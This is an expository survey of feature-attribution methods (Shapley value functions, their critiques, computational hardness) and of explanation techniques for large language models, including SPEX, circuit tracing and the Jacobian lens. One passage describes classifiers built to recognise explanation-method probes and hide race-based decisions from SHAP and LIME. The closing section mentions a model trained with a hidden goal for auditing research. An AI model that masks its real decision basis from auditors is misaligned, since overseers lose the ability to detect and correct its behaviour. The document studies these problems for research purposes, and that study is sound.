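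The study also compared people's ratings with the standard tests. Of the eight definitions, filling in zeros gave the best deletion score, and using cases with a chosen range of predictions gave the best insertion score. Participants rated these two the most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures predicted greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. A developer therefore cannot use a good score as a substitute for asking users, although deletion tests may still measure faithfulness, as they are meant to.

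Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The fraud dataset belongs to Feedzai, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the experiment, although the researchers released the records of all 3,735 reviews. The company has no obvious interest in reporting that explanations fail to improve decisions, but its setting shaped what the study covered. The researchers left out definitions that were too slow for live fraud detection, and they did not follow participants long enough to learn whether practice helps analysts use explanations better.

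## Mathematical objections to Shapley attribution and the replies, from 2019

Silva and colleagues tested eight kinds of attribution on fraud analysts and others. All eight use Shapley's formula and differ only in how they fill in absent features. SHAP's uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them, because it applies only after someone has chosen a value function. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about which choice is right, and some have argued that the usual choices produce numbers that do not explain a prediction.

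### A feature and its copy

Suppose a model outputs its first feature, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, which is 1 if a credit agency has recorded a default and 0 otherwise. The second feature is the same record obtained from another agency, so it always equals the first. Half of all applicants have a default. For an applicant with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so Shapley attribution divides the difference of ½ between the two features.

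| Features present | Conditional value function | Marginal value function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| Only *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only *x*₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The value functions differ only in the third row. If *x*₂ is known to be 1, then *x*₁ must also be 1, so the conditional value function gives 1. The marginal value function draws *x*₁ from all applicants regardless of *x*₂, which gives ½.

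With the conditional value function, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. With the marginal value function, *x*₁ adds 0.5 in both orders and *x*₂ adds nothing, so *x*₁ gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to conditional scores because they can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function rather than the model, and *x*₂ does add to the value in the conditional column. The credit also depends on how many copies of a feature there are. If the bank obtained the same record from ten agencies and still used only one, each record would get 0.05.

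Sparse data make the problem worse. If no two applicants in a dataset have the same income or the same debt, either number is enough to identify the applicant and therefore the output. When every feature identifies the applicant, all the features get equal scores, however the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with the values of a single baseline input.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the marginal value function on causal grounds in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into the model. An applicant's defaults may affect her other records, but changing one field in a program does not change the other fields. To find out how an input affects the output, one should therefore set that input by intervention and leave the others distributed as before. The marginal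 value function does this, which is why many papers call it "interventional". On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software was right to use marginal values, even though their paper presented them as an approximation.

### Impossible inputs

The marginal value function has its own drawback. Calculating the value of *x*₂ alone requires running the model on an applicant with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, and no such applicant exists. This doesn't distort the scores for the model *f* = *x*₁, but it does for *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which gives 0 for every real applicant because the two features are always equal. The conditional scores are 0 for both features, while the marginal scores are ½ and −½ and come entirely from cases that never occur.

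The danger is greater with a trained model, because training does not constrain what the model does on impossible inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that could recognize inputs made up by an explanation method. The classifiers decided by race on real cases and by a harmless feature on made-up ones, so the explanations often pointed to the harmless feature.

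Conditional value functions avoid impossible inputs, but they require estimating how every subset of the features predicts the rest. Errors in those estimates affect the scores.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. A bank that wants to know what its credit model does with each input should use marginal scores, which are true to the model. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease should use conditional scores, which are true to the data. If two genes are almost always active together, a model may rely on either one largely by chance, but the biologist would want to know about both, and conditional scores share the credit between them.

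This settles much of the argument about the copied record. Attributions of 0.5 and 0 are correct about the program, and 0.25 each is a reasonable summary of what the records show about its output. A problem remains when a user wants to know about the program but the program behaves erratically on inputs that nobody will submit.

### Adding up games and adding up models

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that choosing between value functions means choosing between two sets of problems. They also question the axioms. Additivity makes sense for people who play two games and collect the winnings from both, but it is much less clear why an explanation of the sum of two models should be the sum of their explanations.

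Additivity is convenient for algorithms such as TreeSHAP, but users may not need it. Young's proof is a better defence of the Shapley value because it relies on symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity instead of additivity. Someone who rejects the Shapley value therefore has to reject at least one of those three properties, and efficiency is the obvious candidate.

Because Shapley values divide a joint effect among the features, they can hide how the model combines those features. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, where the features are independent and both average 0. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1. If either feature is absent, the average output is 0, so each feature adds 1 when it comes second and nothing when it comes first. Each therefore gets ½. The inputs (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) give the same scores. These are correct Shapley values, but a reader could not tell from them that the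 model multiplies its inputs or that, in the first case, one input was a hundred times larger than the other.

### Causal Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues thought that repairing the value function would require causal assumptions. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) accept this in *Causal Shapley Values*. Like Janzing and colleagues, they use interventions, but they intervene on the real-world features rather than on the program's inputs. The value of a coalition is the average output if someone set its features to their actual values and the other features changed as a result. The scores for the copied record then depend on where the copy came from.

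| How the records are related | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The second agency copies the first | 0.5 | 0 |
| The first agency copies the second | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both copy a court register | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, setting *x*₂ to 1 also makes *x*₁ equal to 1, so *x*₂ affects the output even though the model does not use it. Heskes and colleagues separate direct effects from indirect ones, and all of the 0.25 attributed to *x*₂ is indirect.

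These scores are more informative than either of the standard ones if the causal relations are known. The relations among income, savings, debt and employment usually aren't known in detail. Heskes and colleagues provide a version that needs only a partial causal ordering of the features, but a wrong ordering still produces wrong scores.

### Stating the contrast

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2020) respond to the variety of Shapley values by asking users to specify what they are comparing the prediction with. They start from games with a single reference input. A marginal score is the average over many such games, one for each reference case, and it can hide large differences between them. In the copied-record example, *x*₁ gets 1 when the comparison is with an applicant without a default and 0 when it is with another applicant who has one, and the marginal score of 0.5 is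 the average of the two.

Merrick and Taly propose choosing reference cases to suit the question, estimating the scores and their uncertainty, and grouping similar references so that each group yields its own explanation. A refused applicant might get one explanation when compared with approved applicants of her age and another when compared with approved applicants of her income. This answers the objection that an average is a poor contrast, but it doesn't prevent impossible inputs, because combining an applicant's values with those of a reference case can still produce a person who could not exist.

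### Minimal sufficient sets

A group of researchers in formal logic has objected to SHAP on different grounds. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance that does not involve averages. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

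One of their classifiers has four features, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is like an alarm that sounds only when its maintenance switch is off and exactly one of its three sensors has detected something. The case to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), in which the switch is off, no sensor has detected anything and the alarm is silent.

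If all three sensors are quiet, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off. Every sufficient set must include all three sensors, because with the switch off any one of them could trigger the alarm. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {2, 3, 4}, which makes the sensors relevant and the switch irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 inputs as equally likely. Three produce an alarm, so the average output is 3/16. The table gives the average output before and after the switch's position is known.

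| Sensors already known to be quiet | Average before | Average after | Added by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four scores must sum to 0 − 3/16. The three sensors are interchangeable, so each gets a third of the remainder, about −0.12. The irrelevant switch therefore has the largest score in absolute value.

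Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every non-constant function of four such features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. This happens in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature has the single largest score, as in the alarm, in fewer than 0.2% of the combinations. These counts give every truth table equal weight, although most truth tables look nothing like a trained model.

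*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a shorter example of the reverse error, a regression tree with two features. The tree returns 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. When *x*₁ = 0, it returns −½ if *x*₂ = 0 and 3/2 if *x*₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), fixing *x*₁ alone guarantees an output of 1, so *x*₁ is relevant and *x*₂ is not.

| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
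| Neither | ¾ |
| Only *x*₁ | 1 |
| Only *x*₂ | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature *x*₁ raises the average by ¼ if it comes first and lowers it by ¼ if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature *x*₂ adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is ¼. Changing the two values on the branch where *x*₁ = 0 can give *x*₂ any score while the score of *x*₁ stays at 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) constructs similar cases with continuous models, so the result is not limited to trees with abrupt steps.

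### Whether this relevance is binding

These calculations are correct. Whether they refute SHAP depends on whether an explanation has to respect this definition of relevance.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that Shapley values mislead when they give weight to an irrelevant feature, because such a feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in a minimal sufficient set are fixed. They also appeal to Occam's razor, since a rule that includes an irrelevant feature is longer than necessary. Their definition of relevance is the right one for someone who wants a guarantee. For example, if an alarm's sensor readings are enough to guarantee that it stays silent, an engineer who asks why it did so should be told about the sensors, even if the alarm also has a switch.

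The switch's score instead measures how its setting affects the chance of an alarm. With the switch off, 3 of 8 inputs set off the alarm, and with it on, none do. The switch's score is positive because being off makes an alarm more likely, and the sensors' scores are negative because being quiet makes one less likely. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the switch plays no part in producing or ending the silence, and because they found functions in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one with the same sign. But they assume that only guaranteeing or changing the output counts as importance.

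Suppose that in the two-sensor alarm, sensor 1 is on and sensor 2 is quiet. Sensor 1 alone guarantees the alarm, so sensor 2 is irrelevant. If all four combinations of sensor states are equally likely, the Shapley values are ⅜ for sensor 1 and −⅛ for sensor 2. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, uses a four-feature version of this function and calls the irrelevant features "absolutely unimportant". Yet someone who learned only that sensor 2 was quiet would correctly lower her estimate of the probability that the alarm was ringing from ¾ to ½. That information has some use for predicting the alarm, although it is a poor explanation of why the alarm rang.

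For numerical outputs, relevance also depends on how large a difference one chooses to count. In the regression tree, fixing *x*₂ = 1 leaves 1 and 3/2 as possible outputs. If a difference of ½ is small enough to ignore, *x*₂ alone is sufficient and becomes relevant. The 2025 paper sets the tolerance at ½, which makes *x*₂ relevant under its own definition. The example works with any smaller tolerance, and the 2026 paper avoids the problem by requiring equal outputs.

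The copied credit record is a more serious problem for the logical definition. If every combination of values counts as possible, only *x*₁ guarantees the output, so *x*₂ is irrelevant. If only combinations found in real applicants count, *x*₂ = 1 also guarantees the output, so both features are relevant. Anyone using the logical definition must therefore make the same choice that separates marginal from conditional value functions.

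### Corrected scores and nuSHAP

The group does not want to abandon Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and in 2025 proposed another:

*v*(*S*) = 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

A feature now contributes only when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, as a party in Serrano's parliament contributes only when it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. An irrelevant feature never does this, so it gets 0, while a relevant one always gets a positive score. For the alarm with the maintenance switch, the corrected scores are 0 for the switch and ⅓ for each sensor. For the regression tree, they are 1 and 0. The definition also works when the outputs are categories with no numerical order, which can't be meaningfully averaged.

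The correction also removes information. The scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they cannot show which features counted against a loan applicant or by how much. They are also the same for the two alarm designs described earlier when both sensors are on, because each sensor gets ½ whether the alarm needs one of them or both.

Checking sufficiency is fast for decision trees but can be very slow for neural networks. In *The Explanation Game* (a different work from Merrick and Taly's), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) introduced nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency against only a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the case on those features also has the same output. To estimate the scores, nuSHAP draws random orders of the features, using a method from Castro and colleagues that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had also used.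 In the experiments, the researchers set it to estimate each score to within 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%.

That margin covers the error from drawing orders but not the error from using a sample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are accurate about the data but may not fully reflect the model. With the copied record and a sample of real applicants, nuSHAP's definition gives ½ to each feature, including the one the model never uses. Anyone who objects to conditional scores because they credit an unused feature has the same reason to object to this result.

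The researchers compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two programs' top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the highest ranks most. The averages below use the absolute values of the SHAP scores because nuSHAP's scores have no sign.

| Dataset | Model | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 0.84 |
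| Mux6 | Decision tree | 0.69 |
| Corral | Logistic regression | 0.50 |
| DNA | Boosted trees | 0.43 |
| Spambase | Nearest neighbours | 0.42 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.31 |
| Connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 |
| Spectf | Nearest neighbours | 0.19 |
| Clean1 | Boosted trees | 0.17 |
| Coil2000 | Boosted trees | 0.08 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.00 |

In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues summarized these results as "essentially no correlation", which is wrong for the first few rows. Agreement falls sharply on the datasets with the most features, but the comparison cannot show which program is wrong. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the samples contained about 2,900 inputs on average. A few pixels may be enough to rule out every sampled image with a different label, but far too few to guarantee the network's answer.

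Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their examples justify reassessing conclusions that treat a high score as proof that a feature determined the output, but they don't undermine studies that used scores to suggest a hypothesis and then tested it independently. The case for replacing SHAP with nuSHAP is even weaker. Marques-Silva still called nuSHAP a prototype in July 2026, and the experiments compared its rankings with SHAP's without testing whether they helped anyone.

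### What attributions can say about changes

Users often take a positive score to mean that increasing a feature would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers any method that satisfies both completeness, as defined for integrated gradients, and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, meaning that a model can behave one way near the input and quite differently further away. Neural networks and functions made of a few straight segments both meet this condition.

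A model with a single feature is enough to show the idea. Both models below return 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 1.

| Feature value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each model's output is linear between the listed points. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, since there is only one feature. But a small reduction in the feature lowers model A's output and raises model B's, so nobody could tell from the attribution which model produced it.

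The problem remains in models with more features. Adding a function of one feature that is zero near the applicant and large elsewhere doesn't change how the model behaves near the applicant, but it can shift that feature's SHAP score by any amount. Two models can therefore give the applicant the same SHAP scores but respond in opposite ways to a small change in a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test in which a user decides from the attributions whether a model responds to a change in a certain way. The test's sensitivity is how often it detects the response when there is one, and its specificity is how often it finds no response when there is none. They prove that, in the worst case over the models in the class, the two add up to no more than 1, so a user who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would do as well. The same limit applies to detecting that a model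 relies on a spurious feature and to advising people on how to change a decision.

This result concerns the worst case. It does not imply that scores mislead for most trained models, and engineers have used them to find real faults. It also does not apply when more is known about the model. If the model is linear, for example, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from its baseline gives the exact effect of a unit change. But people turn to attributions when they lack such knowledge, and they cannot tell from the scores whether the model is one of the bad cases.

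The paper also points out that a user who specifies exactly what she wants to know can often find out by running the model repeatedly. A bank can learn whether three fewer enquiries would get an applicant the loan by changing the number and running the model once. It can test whether at least 5% of the small changes within some range would reverse the decision by trying 59 of them at random. If the true share is 5% or more, the chance that none of the 59 reverses the decision is less than 5%. The theorem does not apply to gradients either, because they are not complete. They give the slope at the input, which describes the effect of very small changes only.

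### When exact scores are out of reach

A user who accepts SHAP's definition may still be unable to compute the values. The plain formula requires evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions of *n* features, and for some models there is probably no much faster method.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, if the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. By the efficiency property, the scores add up to the output minus the average output, so anyone who can compute all the scores quickly can also compute the average quickly. The converse is harder to prove, and it means that a fast way to compute the model's average output is enough to compute the scores quickly.

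The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which takes exponential time in the worst case with every known method. The difficulty comes from the final step, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The weighted sum itself, the log-odds, is easy to attribute, so a bank can often avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds instead, but it then has to interpret scores on a scale that few applicants understand.

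Dependence between features can make Shapley scores harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that exact conditional scores can be intractable even for trivial classifiers if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which a single hidden category accounts for all their correlations. The same is true if the conditional averages come directly from the rows of a dataset. This difficulty is in addition to the need to estimate the distribution.

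Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations for Classification over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* that exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently for a large class of classifiers. These classifiers are circuits that combine simple logical steps without counting the same input twice or mixing features between independent parts, and decision trees can be converted into them. Marques-Silva and Huang note that such algorithms allowed SHAP's estimates to be checked against exact values for one family of classifiers.

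Hardness results concern exact computation in the worst case, so sampling can still estimate a score to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01, if the value of each coalition is available. But if the true score is 0.001, an error of 0.01 can reverse its sign. According to Létoffé and colleagues, nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly either.

### What a SHAP score licenses one to infer

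What follows about the model from an exact SHAP score depends on which value function produced it.

| Inference | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| All the scores add up to the output minus the average output | Yes | Yes |
| A non-zero score means that the model uses the feature | Yes, though perhaps only on impossible inputs | No, as the copied record shows |
| A non-zero score means that the feature carries information about the output in real cases | No, as *x*₁ − *x*₂ shows | Yes |
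| A score of 0 means that the feature has no effect | No, because effects can cancel | No, for the same reason |
| A positive score means that increasing the feature would increase the output | No | No |
| A high score means that the feature guarantees the output | No | No |

The second row is useful for auditing. If a bank claims that its model ignores postcodes, one exact marginal score other than 0 for postcode refutes the claim. Scores of 0 for every applicant in a sample would not confirm it, so an auditor who wants confirmation has to inspect the model or change the postcodes and run it again.

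## Explaining large language models, from 2020

A credit model turns a short list of features into one score. A large language model (LLM) takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to its input before computing the next. The input can be many thousands of tokens long, and the output may be a long text or, if the model controls other software, a series of actions.

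### Why scores on tokens tell users less

Attribution methods still work on large language models, but their results are hard to use. If a prompt has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 1,000, scoring every input token for every output token produces five million scores, without counting the influence of the answer's earlier tokens on its later ones. Adding up the scores over the whole answer reduces them to 5,000, but mixes together the reasons for different claims. Individual scores are also harder to interpret. A credit applicant can understand "six enquiries, −20 points", but the effect of a token such as "not" depends on the words around it.

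Some of what determines a model's answer comes from training rather than the input. When a model names the capital of France, attribution can single out "capital" and "France" in the question, but the model learned in training that the answer is Paris. Explanation is also harder when a model takes a series of actions, because a mistake may originate in something the model wrote earlier. If a program deletes the wrong file at step 40 because of a mistaken note it wrote at step 12, attribution may correctly trace the deletion to the note, but someone still has to explain why the program wrote the note.

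In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider input attribution useful for debugging and initial checks, but insufficient for explaining the model's internal computation.

### Shapley values for passages and combinations of words

One way to adapt Shapley values is to use fewer players. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) mentions methods that score whole paragraphs first and then the sentences or words inside them. If an assistant answers a question from ten documents, the documents can be the players, which gives only 1,024 coalitions.

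The value function then has to turn a text into a number. Kang and colleagues use a common method, which is to mask part of the input and measure how probable the model's original answer still is. A passage gets a high score if it made that exact answer more likely. Users often want to know what the model would have written without the passage, but they cannot learn this from the score.

Kang and colleagues focus mainly on words that work in combination. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words individually rate both "never" and "fails" as positive.

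| Words present | Score for positive sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only "never" | −1 |
| Only "fails" | −1 |
| Both | 1 |

Whichever of the two words is added first lowers the score by 1, and adding the other raises it by 2, so each has a Shapley value of ½. A reader could wrongly conclude that "fails" is positive on its own. Interaction scores are −1 for each word and 3 for the pair.

The software library *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) is built for such interactions, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) offers a general method for estimating them. According to Kang and colleagues, neither works beyond about 20 features, because the number of possible interactions grows so fast with the number of features. A text of 128 sentences, for example, contains 341,376 groups of three.

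### How SPEX finds interactions

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids going through all these groups. It relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter to an LLM's output. It writes the value function as a sum with one term for every set *k* of features:

*f*(*m*) = Σₖ *s*(*m*, *k*) *F*(*k*).

Here *m* records which features are present, and *s* is +1 if an even number of the features in *k* are present and −1 if the number is odd. *F*(*k*) is the weight of the set *k*. For the film review, the pair of words has the largest weight, ¾, and each single word has a weight of −¼. The procedure for finding the large weights has four steps.

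1. Run the model on many masked versions of the input. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that the outputs reveal the total weight in each of 256 groups of sets. If few sets matter, most groups contain at most one with a large weight.
2. Repeat the runs with some features switched from masked to present or the reverse. This changes the sign of a set's weight if an odd number of its features were switched, so the pattern of signs over several repetitions identifies the members of the set.
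3. Read the pattern with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from a noisy channel. The noise here comes from the many small weights in the same group.
4. Do all this for three independent groupings, subtract the weights already found, and look again. The large weights together form a surrogate model.

The number of runs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ *n* for *n* features, where the 5 reflects the largest interactions Kang and colleagues expected. That is roughly 27,000 runs for 128 sentences and 38,000 for 1,000 features. Although 27,000 is far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ possible coalitions of 128 sentences, it is still a lot of computing to explain one answer.

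Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about longer texts. On long inputs, its surrogate reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score features individually. In one example, answering a question required combining three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important group of three.

The 20% figure measures fidelity on randomly masked text, much of which is unlike anything a person would write. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets. It also points out that the human annotators produced a flat list of relevant items, so agreement with them does not confirm that the model combined the items the way SPEX reports.

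A case study shows how SPEX might help with debugging. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the trolley was heading away from the people, which removes any reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. An engineer could test this by rewording the puzzle.

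A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer runs of the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* mentions that ProxySPEX achieves similar faithfulness with a tenth as many runs.

### Shapley values for training examples

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). The players are the training examples, and the payoff is the trained model's performance on test data. An example's value is the average improvement from adding it to sets of the other examples, so a mislabelled example can have a negative value. If the data contain two copies of an example and either would have been enough, each copy gets half the credit.

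Calculating Shapley values for training examples in principle requires training a model on every subset of the data. For an LLM, even one more training run is expensive. Barez and colleagues describe alternatives that need less computation, such as estimating an example's influence from gradients or searching the training data for passages that match the output word for word. The gradient estimates accumulate errors and can vary between training runs. A verbatim match shows where a sentence may have come from, but not how the model came to use it.

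### From circuits in image networks to circuit tracing

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what happens inside a model between input and output. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began a series of articles on "circuits" in image networks, meaning groups of connected components that carry out a particular task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly doubted.

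Several of the researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. One of their first results concerned attention heads, which pass information from one token's position to another. Given "ABABA", some heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it, which together lead the model to predict "B". The researchers called this mechanism an induction head.

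Single neurons proved hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. From 2023, researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers call the items "features", although they are patterns inside the network, not inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role.

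In 2025, Anthropic's circuit tracing linked such patterns into diagrams. It replaced parts of a model with a more readable substitute and mapped how internal features led to one another and finally to an output token. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic used this work to trace hidden reasoning steps and rhyme planning in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute is a surrogate model, so its fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only one output token at a time, as Barez and colleagues note, so long answers remain a problem for them too.

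### The spider that appears in neither question nor answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model uses without writing them down. In July 2026, Anthropic presented the work to a general audience in *A global workspace in language models*.

An LLM processes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a long list of numbers, *h*, for that token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to *h* at a given layer affect the corresponding numbers in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

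*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer).

Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's last step, which turns numbers into scores for words, gives a ranked list of the words that *h* tends to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each word also has a direction in the space of possible values of *h*, so researchers can remove one concept and insert another.

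The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's most likely next token was "8". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. They then swapped the "spider" component of *h* for the "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The most likely next token changed from "8" to "6".

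Attribution could show that "webs" and "legs" mattered, but not that the model had identified a spider. A second model might instead have memorized a direct link between spinning webs and the number eight. If both models give the same output for every possible input, their Shapley values are the same, as implementation invariance requires. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model can distinguish the two, because it changes an intermediate step.

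The swap might also have worked because the "ant" direction happens to overlap with the direction for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers at different depths. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then the number of legs.

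On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The remaining failures are a reason not to treat the lens as a complete record of the reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

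Another experiment shows that a model may not use a concept for a task even when the concept appears in the lens. The model read a Spanish passage and was asked either to name an author who wrote in that language or to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens for both tasks. Replacing it with "French" in the model's internal representation changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A word in the readout is therefore a hypothesis about the computation, which researchers need to test by intervening.

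### Two communities and a disputed word

The word "mechanistic" has come to describe a research community as well as methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The narrowest covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The word can also refer to any work by that community, or to all interpretability research.

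The mechanistic interpretability community grew up beside an older one in natural language processing (NLP), whose researchers had analysed the insides of language models since at least 2016. The NLP researchers had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside the field, often because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, gave millions in grants. Until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. These habits may partly explain why the keyword search described earlier found so few publications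 on mechanistic interpretability.

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the new papers ignored earlier results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper did not engage with about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Others said the newcomers were "reinventing" probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to test whether a network's activations contain some piece of information.

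The charge has substance, since Saphra and Wiegreffe can pair many of the newer methods with older ones. But they also credit the induction-head research with explaining how pairs of heads interact, where earlier studies had described heads individually, and they say that newer work on attention more often confirms its findings by intervening on the model. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, argued that the community differed in its culture and research taste. He also conceded that its growing engagement with academic conferences had not extended to the specialized NLP venues. One deterrent had been the NLP association's rules on preprints, which the association has since changed.

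The division has narrowed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has about 29 authors, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profits and universities. Saphra co-wrote a survey with Barez and colleagues that traces the subject back to the 1980s and compares circuits with the automata that researchers extracted from neural networks in the 1990s. Even the original contrast with saliency has faded, because researchers now use gradient-based attribution to find which internal components matter.

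### What the work is supposed to achieve

In 2025, researchers in mechanistic interpretability openly disagreed about the field's aims. Nanda and colleagues argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose tasks that stand in for future safety problems and use whatever method does best on them, even if it ignores the model's internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of a test in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and several teams competed to discover it. Leo Gao defended the "ambitious" aim of understanding a model's computations completely. On this view, partial understanding cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism that nobody has thought to look for.

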